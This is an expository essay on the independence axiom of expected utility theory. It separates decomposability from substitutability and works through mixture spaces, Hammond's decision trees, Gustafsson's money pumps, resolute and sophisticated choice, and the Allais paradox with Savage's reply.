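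Samuelson learned of the axiom from Marschak in 1950 and named it "strong independence". In his 1952 version, if A₁ is at least as good as B₁, and A₂ is at least as good as B₂, then an even chance of A₁ or A₂ is at least as good as an even chance of B₁ or B₂. Several later writers credited him with inventing the axiom, possibly because an editorial note in *Econometrica* did so. According to Fishburn and Wakker, economists did not generally understand that the 1944 theory contained the axiom until Samuelson spoke at a conference in Paris in May 1952.

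Von Neumann and Morgenstern responded in the preface to their 1953 edition that their choice of "natural operations" already covered "the relevant substrate" of the axiom. Malinvaud's argument supports them on this, but a reader who doubted the axiom would have had trouble finding it in order to reject it.

Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 textbook, *Games and Decisions*, treats reduction as a separate assumption about preferences. It lists reduction alongside substitutability and uses an indifference sign where von Neumann and Morgenstern had an equals sign. The list therefore allows for an agent that breaks either assumption and keeps the other.

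Multiplying the probabilities of the two stages gives the correct final probability only if the second-stage probabilities are conditional on reaching the second stage. Suppose that tails on a fair coin toss gives prize c and heads leads to a second stage, which gives a for heads and b for tails. If the second stage uses a new toss, the final probability of a is 0.25. If it reuses the first toss, everyone who reaches the second stage has heads, and the final probability of a is 0.5. Someone who answers 0.25 in the second case has made a mistake about probability, whatever their taste for gambling. Decomposability applies after this calculation, when the agent knows the final probabilities and has to decide whether anything else matters.

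### Mixture spaces

Israel Herstein and John Milnor took a different route in 1953. They proved the theorem for any "mixture space", which is a set with an operation that combines any two members x and y in any proportion and satisfies three conditions:

- 1x + 0y = x.
- λx + (1−λ)y = (1−λ)y + λx.
- λ(μx + (1−μ)y) + (1−λ)y = λμx + (1−λμ)y.

The last condition is 3:C:b again, but here it is part of the definition of mixing, which comes before any preferences. The axioms about preferences are completeness and transitivity, continuity, and an independence axiom in the indifference form. Independence only has to hold for equal mixtures: if x ~ x′, then ½x + ½y ~ ½x′ + ½y.

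Von Neumann and Morgenstern had listed reduction among their axioms and left substitutability in the setup. Herstein and Milnor did the reverse.

The members of a mixture space need not be gambles. For example, sums of money form a mixture space if we define the equal mixture of $100 and $0 as a sure $50. No chance is involved, but all three conditions hold because they are true of averages.

Herstein and Milnor's theorem applies to whatever satisfies the conditions, but it doesn't establish whether a particular collection of real options does. If an agent can choose between a gamble with two coin tosses and one with a single draw, the last condition holds only if we agree to count these as the same option whenever their final probabilities match.

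### When lotteries are distributions

Most modern presentations define a lottery as a probability distribution over final prizes. *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory*, an online introduction, asks how an agent evaluates a lottery whose prizes are tickets for other lotteries, and answers by calculating the final probabilities. It does this before stating any axioms about preferences, which it gives in a version that N. E. Jensen published in 1967. The calculation correctly gives the probabilities that the agent faces, but it doesn't show how the agent evaluates them.

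The introduction uses stages again to explain the independence axiom. In its example, an agent chooses between a pair of two-stage lotteries that both lead to r with the same probability at the first stage. The agent is equally well off under either lottery if r comes up, so the choice should depend only on the other branch. This argument is appealing for two-stage lotteries, but the axiom it supports is about probability distributions, which have no stages.

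The squaring agent that folds back can accept everything in the argument. It is indifferent between b and [0.8: a, 0.2: c], and it stays indifferent when either one is in the second stage of a lottery that otherwise gives a. But it values the one-stage lottery [0.5: a, 0.5: b] at 0.73 and [0.9: a, 0.1: c] at 0.81, while independence for distributions requires indifference between them. So when lotteries are distributions, the independence axiom combines substitutability and decomposability, and someone who rejects only decomposability will appear to reject independence.

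### The case for needing no axiom

Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden (2023) argue explicitly in *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* that decomposability doesn't have to be an axiom. They study the choice between algorithms that always give the right answer but take varying amounts of time. Average running time can be a poor guide, because one enormous run can dominate the average even if the user would have stopped it long before it finished. They instead derive a utility for running times from six axioms. Four, including independence, are adapted from the usual theory, and the other two amount to assuming that the user wants an answer and wants it soon.

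Their proof still contains the step that normally requires decomposability. Suppose a one-second run is exactly as good to the user as a 90% chance of an instant answer, with no answer otherwise, and a one-minute run is exactly as good as a 30% chance. Consider an algorithm that takes one second half the time and one minute the other half. By independence, it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the 90% chance and the 30% chance. The proof then treats the coin toss as identical to a 60% chance of an instant answer.

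Graham and colleagues justify equating a compound lottery with the simple lottery that has the same final probabilities by saying that "a distribution over distributions is a distribution and no preference can change this fact". They are right about agents that choose between distributions, because an axiom of decomposability would add nothing for such agents. But they also claim that the equality holds whatever the outcomes are, provided that we read [p: A, 1−p: B] as a lottery that gives a draw from A or a draw from B, which is too strong. If a ticket for a second draw can itself be a prize, a 50% chance of the ticket differs from a lottery that never issues one, even when the final prizes have the same probabilities.

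*Multiagent Systems*, which Leyton-Brown also co-wrote, lists decomposability as an axiom. This is consistent with the 2023 paper because the textbook allows lotteries to be prizes, while the paper identifies each algorithm with its distribution of running times.

Graham and colleagues add a practical argument. When a randomised algorithm chooses between two subroutines, the user sees only an answer arriving after some amount of time, not a coin toss followed by a second draw. She may learn something while she waits, since two seconds without an answer rules out a subroutine that always finishes in one. But any other algorithm with the same distribution of running times would give her the same probabilities for the remaining wait, so the argument still holds.

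This is a good reason for the user to ignore the stages, and it is about preferences. If the mathematical equality were enough, it wouldn't matter what the user could see. But if the program displayed the name of the subroutine it had chosen, the argument would no longer apply, even though the distribution of running times would be the same. Graham and colleagues leave open whether the structure of chance matters in other settings.

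They present the argument as a defence of independence, but it supports only part of that axiom. The squaring agent that reduces first also considers only the final distribution, yet it violates substitutability. A user who sees only running times could choose the same way.

Another of their arguments is more relevant to substitutability. They suggest that many known violations of independence come from a wish to avoid the worst outcome. An investor who has lost $10 million can't decide to have lost less, but someone running a slow algorithm can stop it, which makes the worst outcome milder. The user may still not weight that outcome in proportion to its probability.

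### The identification as an assumption

Fishburn and Wakker identify lotteries with distributions by assuming that an agent is indifferent between any two gambles that produce the same distribution of prizes. They use Savage's framework, in which a gamble assigns a prize to each possible state of the world. Two gambles on a die can then differ even though their probabilities match. For example, one might pay $10 on 1, 2 or 3, and the other $10 on an even number. The assumption therefore excludes any concern about which event brings the prize, as well as any concern about the stages of a gamble.

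The assumption that only the probability distribution over prizes matters has content, because it adds to what Savage's sure-thing principle implies. That principle holds that a choice between two gambles shouldn't depend on the states where they give the same prize. With three or more possible events and the usual ordering and continuity conditions, it implies that a gamble's value is a sum with one term for each event. The terms can follow different rules, so that $10 might add more value on an even number than on an odd one. These conditions alone therefore don't give expected utility. If the events are equally likely, the assumption about distributions means that moving prizes from one event to another doesn't change the gamble's value. The terms must then follow the same rule, apart from constants, which gives expected utility.

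The dispute arises partly because "lottery" can mean either a process or its distribution. Suppose a transport planner defines a journey as its length in minutes. A direct train that takes three hours is then the same journey as three one-hour trains, so no passenger can prefer one to the other. The total time is the same, but that doesn't show that passengers are indifferent to changing trains.

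Each definition of a lottery makes some agents impossible to describe. The two squaring agents show which:

| Definition | Agent that reduces first | Agent that folds back |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract utilities (von Neumann and Morgenstern) | No description, because mixing its indifference classes has no single result | Violates 3:C:b |
| Distributions over final prizes | Violates independence | Violates independence on one-stage lotteries; its views on stages have no description |
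| Trees that keep their stages | Violates substitutability | Violates decomposability |

Only trees can represent both agents and show where they differ. Distributions are simpler and lose nothing if the agent doesn't care about stages. If it does care, distributions can make its choices look stranger than they are. Suppose it pays a dollar to turn [0.25: a, 0.25: b, 0.5: c] into the version with two coin tosses. An observer who recorded only final probabilities would see it choose the same chances of the same prizes, each reduced by a dollar, and might conclude that it prefers less money.

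## The view that both axioms bind every rational agent

We can describe agents that violate either axiom by drawing lotteries as trees, but this doesn't settle whether those agents are rational. Many decision theorists hold that they aren't. The oldest defence of substitutability starts from the fact that a lottery yields only one of its prizes. Later defenders consider sequences of choices and argue that an agent that violates the axiom comes into conflict with its own plans.

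### Prizes that never combine

Outside lotteries, swapping one thing for an equally good one can change the value of the whole. A person with no shoes may be indifferent between a left shoe and a right shoe, but if she already has a right shoe, she will much prefer the left one. Fishburn and Wakker use shoes as their example of complementarity, where having more of one good makes another more valuable.

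The lottery [0.5: left shoe, 0.5: right shoe] never yields a pair, so this reason for caring about the swap does not apply. Von Neumann and Morgenstern noted in 1944 that mutually exclusive alternatives cannot complement each other. They used this point to support the condition that a mixture of two options ranks between them, which is weaker than substitutability.

Samuelson defended the full axiom by appealing to the mutual exclusiveness of a lottery's prizes. Fishburn and Wakker recount that Savage first persuaded him in 1950 with an argument about betting, but that summer Samuelson found mutual exclusiveness more convincing. He later described "much brooding over the magic words". He argued that if a and b are equally good, replacing a with b makes a difference only when that entry comes up. The agent then has a or b alone, so the other prizes can't make either one more or less valuable.

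The philosopher Edward McClennen objected in 1983 that ruling out one kind of interaction doesn't rule out every kind (reported in Wakker 1988, *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*). For example, the agent that squares the chance of the better prize gives b a weight of 0.75 in a coin toss with a, but only 0.25 in a coin toss with c. The agent never receives two prizes together, yet the weight of b depends on which other prize it might have received. Samuelson's argument removes the ordinary reason for this pattern, but we need a further argument to show that the pattern is irrational.

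### Savage's businessman

In Savage's 1954 example, a businessman is deciding whether to buy a piece of property before an election. He would buy it if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would. Savage concludes that he should buy it without knowing who will win, since learning the result couldn't change his decision.

The same reasoning seems to support substitutability. Suppose a coin toss gives a for heads, and the agent must decide now whether tails will give b or the gamble [0.8: a, 0.2: c], which it regards as exactly as good as b. The decision makes no difference if the coin lands heads, and the two options are equally good if it lands tails, so the agent should be indifferent before the toss as well. The squaring agent that reduces first is not indifferent, because it values the option with b at 0.73 and the option with the gamble at 0.81.

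Friedman and Savage tried to derive independence from similar reasoning in 1952. Fishburn and Wakker judge the derivation not entirely rigorous, partly because a gamble that depends on an event can't readily be identified with the same gamble on its own. The squaring agent can hold that the gamble and b are equally good by themselves, but that the gamble is better to have after tails when heads would have given a. The businessman doesn't need to separate these judgements, since he would buy in either case.

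According to Wakker, McClennen raised the related difficulty that we can divide the same mixture into cases in more than one way. For example, [0.9: a, 0.1: c] could be a coin toss between a and the gamble with an 80% chance of a, or a coin toss between two copies of itself. Under the first division, it ties with [0.5: a, 0.5: b] on both heads and tails. Under the second, a is better than the 90% gamble on one side of the coin, but the 90% gamble is better than b on the other, so reasoning by cases gives no answer. A defender can reply that one division with a clear answer is enough, but this assumes that reasoning by cases is sound for lotteries, which the squaring agent denies.

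### Three principles and a small tree

Defenders can avoid this impasse by letting the agent make the second decision after the coin has landed. The comparison between the two prizes is then a real choice, and we can ask how it should relate to what the agent wanted beforehand. In the tree below, the circle is a chance step and the square is a choice:

```
               ┌── x
  ┌──  p  ──── □
  │            └── y
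──○
  └── 1−p ──── z
```

The agent gets z with probability 1−p. Otherwise it reaches the square and chooses between x and y. Three principles about this situation together entail substitutability:

- **Decomposability.** The agent judges a plan only by the final probabilities that the plan gives to the prizes.
- **Follow-through.** The agent carries out the plan that it judged best at the start.
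- **Forward-looking choice.** At a later choice, the agent ignores prizes that can no longer occur.

Suppose that the agent strictly prefers y to x. When it reaches the square, z is no longer possible, so forward-looking choice requires it to take y. Follow-through then implies that it can't have judged the plan to take x strictly better than the plan to take y. Decomposability implies that these plans are worth the same as the lotteries [p: x, 1−p: z] and [p: y, 1−p: z], respectively. So the agent can't strictly prefer the first lottery to the second.

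Suppose that x and y are equally good but the agent strictly prefers the lottery with x to the one with y. We can add a bonus to y that is too small to reverse this preference. The agent then strictly prefers y with the bonus to x but still prefers the lottery with x, a combination we have just ruled out. Equally good prizes must therefore be interchangeable, at least for an agent that responds to small bonuses in this way.

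In the best-known argument of this kind, the economist Peter Hammond derives the independence axiom from requirements on behaviour in decision trees (*Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, 1988). Grilo (2026), under the same title, shares a machine-written summary of the premises, which Hammond called "a very good summary of the most important parts".

Hammond starts with a rule that picks out one or more acceptable options at every choice in every finite decision tree. The acceptable options must depend only on the part of the tree still ahead (forward-looking choice). If two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour must also lead to the same consequences in both, however different the trees look.

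This second requirement takes the place of both decomposability and follow-through. The agent could face the tree above, or it could choose once and for all between the plan to take x and the plan to take y. Both situations offer the same final probabilities, so the agent must end up with the same result in each. Hammond derives all of expected utility theory by also assuming that acceptable choices vary continuously with the probabilities.

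However, Hammond's theorem treats two options as equally good whenever the rule accepts both. Someone who couldn't compare them and picked one arbitrarily would behave the same way, as Grilo acknowledges in the discussion below the summary. The theorem therefore constrains what an agent does, but it doesn't show that the agent judges the options equally good.

### The defence of decomposability

This argument can't persuade anyone who doubts decomposability, since it is one of the three principles. Hammond defends decomposability by extending the idea of a relevant consequence. In *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1992), he argues that this extension makes many familiar criticisms of expected utility disappear. If regret or the process of deciding ought to affect a choice, a full description of the consequences should mention it. Once the description includes everything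 that matters, the number of chance steps can't give the agent any further reason to prefer one option.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends the usual axioms of expected utility one at a time but gives no separate argument for decomposability. He defines a prospect as a probability distribution over final outcomes, which leaves out the stages of a lottery from the start. It would also be hard to exploit an agent merely because it violates decomposability. If the agent pays a dollar to turn one coin toss into two, it has what it wanted and has no reason to pay to change back. The case for decomposability therefore depends mainly on Hammond's claim about consequences, while substitutability has further support from arguments about sequences of choices.

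### A predictable change of mind

An agent that accepts decomposability but violates substitutability can run into trouble in the small tree. Let G be the gamble [0.8: a, 0.2: c], and let d be a sure prize worth 0.65. The agent has a 0.5 chance of a, and otherwise chooses between G and d. It reduces compound lotteries first, then squares the probabilities.

The plan to take G is worth 0.81, as before. The plan to take d is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.65 = 0.7375, so the agent plans to take G. But if the coin does not award a and the agent reaches the choice, G by itself is worth 0.64, slightly less than d's 0.65.

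| Plan | Worth of the whole tree in advance | Worth of the prize on reaching the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Take G | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Take d | 0.7375 | 0.65 |

If the agent takes what it then prefers, it ends up with d, so the tree was worth 0.7375 to it from the start. By its own standards at the start, it would have been better off if d had never been available. It would give up anything worth less than 0.0725 beforehand to have d removed.

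Hammond's 1992 paper treats this as the main drawback of rival theories, which create a risk that the agent will revise its plans "even though nothing unforeseen has happened in the meantime". The squaring agent knew from the start that it might miss a and have to choose between G and d. It has since learned only which of the two outcomes it foresaw has happened.

In later work on what he calls prerationality, Hammond describes the same failing in terms of regret. He proves that an agent has a rule for avoiding predictably regrettable consequences only if its preferences satisfy independence and several other conditions.

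### Money pumps

Gustafsson uses the change of mind to build a money pump, a set of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew about all the offers in advance. His first example is a professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. A dean charges the professor $20 for each exchange to a preferred contract. After three exchanges, the professor has contract A again and is $60 poorer.

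That simple scheme works only on someone who doesn't look ahead, because a person who knew about all three offers could foresee where the exchanges would lead and refuse one. Gustafsson therefore designs his pumps for agents who use backward induction, predicting what they would do at the last choice and working back to the first.

In the pump for violations of independence, the squaring agent starts with a coin toss between a and G, worth 0.81. A trader makes two offers, and the agent knows about both:

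- Before the toss, the agent can pay a small fee that makes the trader go away. Say the fee lowers the value of every prize by 0.01.
- If the agent refuses and the coin lands on G, the trader will offer to exchange G for d at no charge.

The agent prefers d to G, so it predicts that it would accept the exchange. Refusing the first offer is therefore worth 0.7375, while paying the fee leaves it with a lottery worth 0.80, so it pays. But it could have kept the original coin toss for free by refusing both offers. However the coin and the gamble turn out, it ends up 0.01 worse off than if it had refused both.

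This argument assumes little about the agent's preferences. The agent must look ahead, choose by its current preferences at each point, and be willing to pay something for what it strictly prefers. But the argument rules out only reversals, where an agent strictly prefers y to x and also strictly prefers the lottery with x to the lottery with y. Gustafsson notes that this version of independence is too weak to yield expected utility, even with the other standard axioms. He also stresses in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* that different versions of independence need different assumptions to defend them.

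The pump argument needs a further step for substitutability, because that axiom concerns equally good prizes. The squaring agent values b and G equally. If we make every prize in G worse by 0.01, the agent strictly prefers b to the worsened gamble, by 0.64 to 0.63. But it still prefers a coin toss between a and the worsened gamble, worth about 0.80, to a coin toss between a and b, worth only 0.73, so the same pump works.

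To make this step in general, Gustafsson assumes completeness, transitivity and a dominance principle on which making one prize in a lottery worse, without changing the probabilities, makes the lottery worse. Lara Buchak, a philosopher who defends some violations of independence, accepts an even stronger dominance principle, so this part of the argument doesn't beg the question against her.

Another of Gustafsson's pumps uses the fact that the squaring agent's preference between G and d depends on the other prize. The agent prefers a coin toss between a and G to one between a and d. But if c replaces a, it prefers the toss with d, worth 0.1625, to the toss with G, worth 0.16. The counterexamples to independence by Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg have the same pattern.

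Suppose a first coin decides which lottery the agent will hold. Heads gives it an even chance of G or c, and tails gives it an even chance of d or a. A trader then offers to replace G with d after heads, or d with G after tails. The trader charges a fee for each exchange, which lowers the value of every prize by 0.002. The agent accepts in both cases, since 0.1605 is more than 0.16 and 0.808 is more than 0.7375.

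Before the first toss, the agent had a one-quarter chance of each of G, c, d and a. With the exchanges, it still has a one-quarter chance of each, less the fee. An agent that foresees this would pay half the fee in advance to make the trader go away, even though it could refuse every offer and pay nothing.

### Four ways to reject the argument

The squaring agent loses money only if it accepts all the assumptions about how it chooses. Critics of the argument reject different ones. The economist Uzi Segal gives up decomposability. Mark Machina, also an economist, argued in 1989 that risks an agent has already borne can still count in a later choice. McClennen argued in 1990 that an agent can simply keep to its plan. The economists Edi Karni and Zvi Safra consider an agent that foresees its change of mind and plans around it. Applied to the tree with G and d, these responses give the following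 results:

| Response | Principle rejected | Prize taken at the choice | Worth of the tree in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the stages matter (Segal) | Decomposability | d | 0.7375 |
| Let past risks count (Machina) | Forward-looking choice | G | 0.81 |
| Keep to the plan (McClennen) | Forward-looking choice | G | 0.81 |
| Plan around the change (Karni and Safra) | Follow-through | d | 0.7375 |

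An agent that folds back, as in Segal's response, never changes its mind. It values the plan to take G at only 0.73, so from the beginning it prefers the plan to take d. The other three responses keep decomposability.

### Letting past risks count

When Machina's agent reaches the choice between G and d, it remembers that it had a 0.5 chance of a. It still compares the two complete lotteries, at 0.81 and 0.7375, rather than G and d by themselves, so it takes G, as it planned. It has no reason to pay the trader in the first pump because it knows that it would refuse to exchange G for d.

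The same agent would choose differently if the prize that didn't come up had been c. Its complete lotteries would then be worth 0.16 with G and 0.1625 with d, so it would take d. Two people with the same squaring rule and the same two options ahead of them could therefore choose differently because one had missed a and the other had avoided c.

Defenders of the axioms compare caring about what might have happened to the sunk cost fallacy, where someone sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive. Machina tried to answer this charge, but Gustafsson argues that he shows only that earlier choices can affect the value of present options, as when someone who has already eaten may get less from a second meal. On Gustafsson's view, Machina would need to show that something the agent never received can have such an effect. Machina's best-known example is a parent who tosses a coin to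 decide which child gets a treat. Gustafsson thinks this example fails too, because a fair result and an unfair one are different outcomes.

The comparison with sunk costs is imperfect because the film-goer hopes to get value from money that is gone, while Machina's agent is carrying out a policy that it judged best and still endorses as a whole. But if past risks count, the agent needs to know how far back to look. A gamble it survived ten years ago belongs to the same tree as the coin toss a minute ago, and a rule such as squaring can make the present choice depend on both. Forward-looking choice avoids this problem because the agent needs to know only what can still happen.

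### Keeping to the plan

McClennen's response is known as resolute choice. A resolute agent acts on the plan it adopted, even if it would have chosen differently without the plan. In the example, it decides at the start to take G and does so when the time comes. The tree is therefore worth 0.81 to it in advance, compared with 0.7375 for an agent that can't keep to a plan.

Gustafsson's main objection is that resolute choice looks less attractive once we ask what the agent is thinking when it reaches the choice. The agent may still prefer d, all things considered, but take G anyway, which Gustafsson thinks is irrational. The plan made sense while the agent still had a chance of a, but that chance is gone, and the agent now has to choose between d and G when it wants d more.

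The agent might instead change its preferences when it adopts the plan, so that it prefers G to d by the time it chooses. It then avoids the pump, but only by giving up the preferences that the pump was used to criticise. Gustafsson counts this as a success for the argument. He adds that it would be more worrying if otherwise rational people repeatedly lost money without revising their preferences.

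The plan could also work by making it impossible for the agent to take d. Gustafsson compares this to Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens' song. But Odysseus needed a rope, and an agent likewise needs some way of binding itself. If it has one, the tree should show this as an extra option at the start, and the trader can set up a case where that option is missing or costs too much.

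In a more promising version, the agent cares about keeping to its plan. It then chooses between "G, having kept to the plan" and "d, having broken the plan", and it could prefer the first without contradicting its preference for d over G in other situations. This also threatens Hammond's assumption that the agent's rule covers every finite tree, because prizes that include facts about the rest of the tree can't be placed in just any tree. Gustafsson replies that the mere fact of having made a plan gives the agent no reason to care about keeping it once the reasons for adopting it have lapsed.

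For ties, an agent can also use a modest form of resolute choice, keeping to its plan as long as it doesn't prefer to break it. An agent that planned to take G over the equally good prize b could then take G without acting against any preference. But if taking b came with a small bonus, the agent would prefer to break its plan, and this form of resoluteness would no longer require it to take G.

Gustafsson's objections are strongest against an agent that admits it prefers d to G. But a resolute agent can deny this and say that its preference between d and G in isolation isn't its preference after missing a chance of a. This is Machina's answer, and the disagreement would again be about whether a later choice should ignore prizes that can no longer occur.

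### Planning around the change

An agent can also accept that it will change its mind and allow for this in advance, which economists call sophisticated choice. The sophisticated agent in the example knows that it would take d, so it disregards the plan to take G and values the tree at 0.7375. Because it considers only plans that it will carry out, it doesn't follow the plan it would judge best if every plan were open to it.

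Wakker reports a 1986 result by Karni and Safra about English auctions, in which the price rises as people bid. In these auctions, independence is equivalent to the condition that a bidder doesn't prefer in advance a bidding plan she knows she won't follow. So a bidder who violates independence may have to set aside the plan she likes most and look for one she will keep to.

This response doesn't protect the agent from the money pumps, which Gustafsson designed for agents that look ahead. A sophisticated agent pays the trader because it correctly predicts its later choice. Its supporters can say that the payment is sensible because the agent can't rely on itself to carry out the plan to refuse both offers. Gustafsson discusses this reply for cyclic preferences and grants that the first payment may be rational given the agent's preferences. He objects to the preferences themselves, which are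 the only reason the agent can't rely on itself. The same answer applies to the squaring agent.

People sometimes pay to remove their own options, and we don't always think less of them for it. Someone trying to eat less might pay extra for a smaller packet of biscuits. But she expects her appetite to change once the packet is open, whereas the squaring agent values a, c, d and G by themselves as it did before the toss, and only its exposure to a has changed.

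Wakker uses the sophisticated agent to defend independence in another way. Suppose the agent must choose between G and d, and it can either choose before the toss or look at the coin first, free of charge. If it chooses before the toss, it picks G and has a lottery worth 0.81. If it looks first, it will take d whenever the coin rules out a, which makes the lottery worth 0.7375, so it refuses to look.

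An agent that maximises expected utility never has a reason to refuse free information, as long as the information doesn't change anything else, because it can always ignore what it learns and do what it would have done anyway. Wakker argues that, conversely, an agent that never refuses free information must satisfy independence, given completeness, transitivity and continuity. He thinks rational agents should always accept free information, and offers this as a reason to keep the axiom.

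People may have good reasons to avoid information, such as fear of bad news or a wish to avoid responsibility. Wakker would include these in the description of the situation. The squaring agent has no such reason, and looking at the coin would take it no effort. It refuses to look only because it knows what it would do with the information.

A referee objected that the argument assumes follow-through, which is close to assuming independence. Wakker replies that he assumes only that the agent takes what it prefers after seeing the coin and can foresee this, not that it approves of that choice beforehand. This answers the referee, but the argument still depends on forward-looking choice. An agent that lets past risks count, or keeps to its plan, could look at the coin and still take G. The tree would be worth 0.81 to it either way, so it would have no reason to refuse.

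Wakker also concedes that his defence may look circular, because he answers each apparent exception by saying that the information must have changed something else. He suggests readers may prefer to treat the paper as a proposal about the conditions decision theory should place on its basic concepts.

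## The view that equally good prizes are not always interchangeable

Despite the money-pump arguments, many economists and some philosophers keep decomposability and give up substitutability. They accept that only final probabilities matter but deny that we can value each prize in a lottery separately from the others. Most of them start from a problem that the French economist Maurice Allais presented at the 1952 conference in Paris and published the following year.

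### Allais's four gambles

The problem consists of two choices. The prizes, which Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, lists in millions of francs, are large enough to change most people's lives. The first choice is between:

- **Gamble 1:** 100 for certain.
- **Gamble 2:** 500 with probability 0.10, 100 with probability 0.89, and nothing with probability 0.01.

The second choice is between:

- **Gamble 3:** 100 with probability 0.11, and nothing otherwise.
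- **Gamble 4:** 500 with probability 0.10, and nothing otherwise.

People usually choose Gamble 1 and Gamble 4, but no utilities can fit both choices. Let winning nothing have utility 0, winning 100 have utility v, and winning 500 have utility 1. If Gamble 1 has the higher expected utility, v is greater than 0.10 + 0.89v, so 0.11v is greater than 0.10. If Gamble 4 has the higher expected utility, 0.11v is less than 0.10.

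To see which axiom is responsible, let K be the lottery [10/11: 500, 1/11: nothing]. An 0.11 chance of K gives a 0.10 chance of 500 and a 0.01 chance of nothing. Decomposability therefore lets us split every gamble into a part with probability 0.11 and a part with probability 0.89:

| Gamble | With probability 0.11 | With probability 0.89 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | K | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | nothing |
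| 4 | K | nothing |

Within each pair, the gambles share the 0.89 part and differ only in whether the 0.11 part gives 100 or K. According to the independence axiom, someone who prefers 100 to K should choose Gambles 1 and 3, and someone who prefers K should choose Gambles 2 and 4. A person who gives the usual answers, Gambles 1 and 4, violates the axiom, but we can't tell which choice is the violation until we ask her to choose between 100 and K by themselves. It is Gamble 4 if she prefers 100 and Gamble 1 if she prefers K.

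The usual answers also conflict with substitutability for equally good prizes. Suppose a sure sum x is exactly as good to her as K. Under substitutability, x can replace K in Gamble 2, which gives [0.11: x, 0.89: 100]. She prefers Gamble 1 to this, so x must be less than 100. Replacing K with x in Gamble 4 gives [0.11: x, 0.89: nothing]. She prefers this to Gamble 3, so x must be more than 100.

She could escape the contradiction by rejecting decomposability, since we used it to bring K into the gambles. Allais didn't reject decomposability. Fishburn (1988) reports in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory* that reduction is a basic axiom of Allais's theory.

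### When a good result is certain

Allais's explanation is that certainty has a value of its own. Gamble 1 guarantees a fortune, and anyone who takes Gamble 2 gives up that guarantee. Neither Gamble 3 nor Gamble 4 guarantees anything, and their chances of winning are nearly the same, so people choose the one with the larger prize.

In the table, Gambles 1 and 3 both give 100 in the 0.11 part. This prize makes 100 certain in Gamble 1, where the other part also gives 100, but not in Gamble 3. On this view, the worth of a prize can depend on what else the lottery might have given.

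Samuelson argued that the prizes in a lottery can't affect one another's value because the agent never receives two of them. Allais can agree that the agent receives only one prize, because the guarantee belongs to the lottery as a whole. Fishburn also cites the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that a person may associate two prizes even when she can't have both. She might rank b above c when the other possible prize is a, and c above b when it is something else.

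Economists later treated the problem mainly as evidence about how people behave. Mongin argues that Allais meant it as an argument about the "rational man", not the "real man". Allais thought that a very prudent person could give the usual answers without making a mistake. He also wrote of an "experimental definition of rationality", which Mongin interprets as a proposal to find people who are rational by some other test and then see which rules they accept on reflection.

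Allais's theory values a lottery by the average psychological value of its prizes, adjusted up or down for how those values spread around the average. Fishburn notes that Allais never gave a full formula for this adjustment. Allais did require that shifting probability towards larger sums never makes a lottery worse, so his theory rules out some preferences.

### Savage's numbered tickets

Allais put the two choices to Savage over lunch at the Paris conference. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, recount that Savage gave the usual answers, which violated the theory he had come to present. In his 1954 book, he explained why he had changed his mind. He imagined each gamble as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. With Allais's francs in place of Savage's dollars, the gambles pay as follows:

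| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | nothing | 500 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | nothing |
| 4 | nothing | 500 | nothing |

If one of tickets 12 to 100 is drawn, both gambles in a pair give the same prize, so Savage considered only the first eleven tickets, where the two pairs offer the same choice. He preferred the sure sum there, so he kept Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He still felt drawn to his first answers, but he wrote that in switching "I have corrected an error". In a passage quoted in the blog post *The Noble Savage* (2010), he granted that in one sense preferences, "being entirely subjective, cannot be in error", but he thought that in a subtler sense they could be.

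Dietrich and colleagues examine whether Savage changed his mind by reasoning or only by obeying a theory. The philosopher John Broome doubts that believing a principle to be a requirement of rationality is enough for someone to reason her way to satisfying it. Dietrich and colleagues argue that Savage avoids this problem because his reasoning doesn't start from a claim about what rationality requires. They don't conclude that economists can identify errors in other people's choices. Savage changed his mind by his own judgment, and someone else could study the same table and still choose Gambles 1 and 4.

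Allais replied that dividing a gamble into parts destroys it as a whole. Once Savage sets aside tickets 12 to 100, he can no longer see that Gamble 1 pays 100 on every ticket, which was the reason for choosing it. Setting those tickets aside is justified only if the part the gambles share doesn't matter, which Allais denied.

Anyone who keeps decomposability has to accept the table, since it gives every prize the right probability. But decomposability also allows other tables, so McClennen's point about dividing the same mixture in different ways applies too. Suppose Gamble 3 pays 100 on tickets 1 to 11, as before, and Gamble 4 pays 500 on tickets 12 to 21. Gamble 3 is now better on the first eleven tickets and Gamble 4 is better on the next ten, so reasoning by cases does not show which gamble to choose.

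Fishburn takes a position between the two. He finds independence attractive when the gambles depend on the same tickets, but unconvincing when each gamble has its own draw. The final probabilities are the same in both cases, so someone who chooses Gamble 3 when the tickets are shared and Gamble 4 when the draws are separate violates decomposability. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) therefore suggests that the dispute between Allais and Savage can be refocused on transitivity and reduction.

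The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman defended independence in a different way, by comparing it with dominance, the rule that one lottery can't be worse than another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of prize. People obey both rules when they can easily see that the rules apply, and often break them otherwise. Few theorists conclude that dominance is mistaken, so violations alone can't show that independence is. Fishburn answers that dominance simply extends the preference for more money over less, while independence is only one of many possible rules for combining lotteries.

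### Mixtures of equally good lotteries

A theory that dropped substitutability without replacing it would permit too much, so Allais's successors looked for weaker conditions. One is betweenness, which requires that if L ~ M, then [p: L, 1−p: M] ~ L for every p. This is close to Friedman and Savage's weaker condition from 1948.

Betweenness is a special case of substitutability. If L and M are equally good, replacing L with M in [p: L, 1−p: M] leaves M for certain. Betweenness allows such a replacement only when the rest of the lottery is exactly as good as L. This fits Allais's reason well, since a prize can hardly gain or lose value from what else might have happened if the alternative is equally good.

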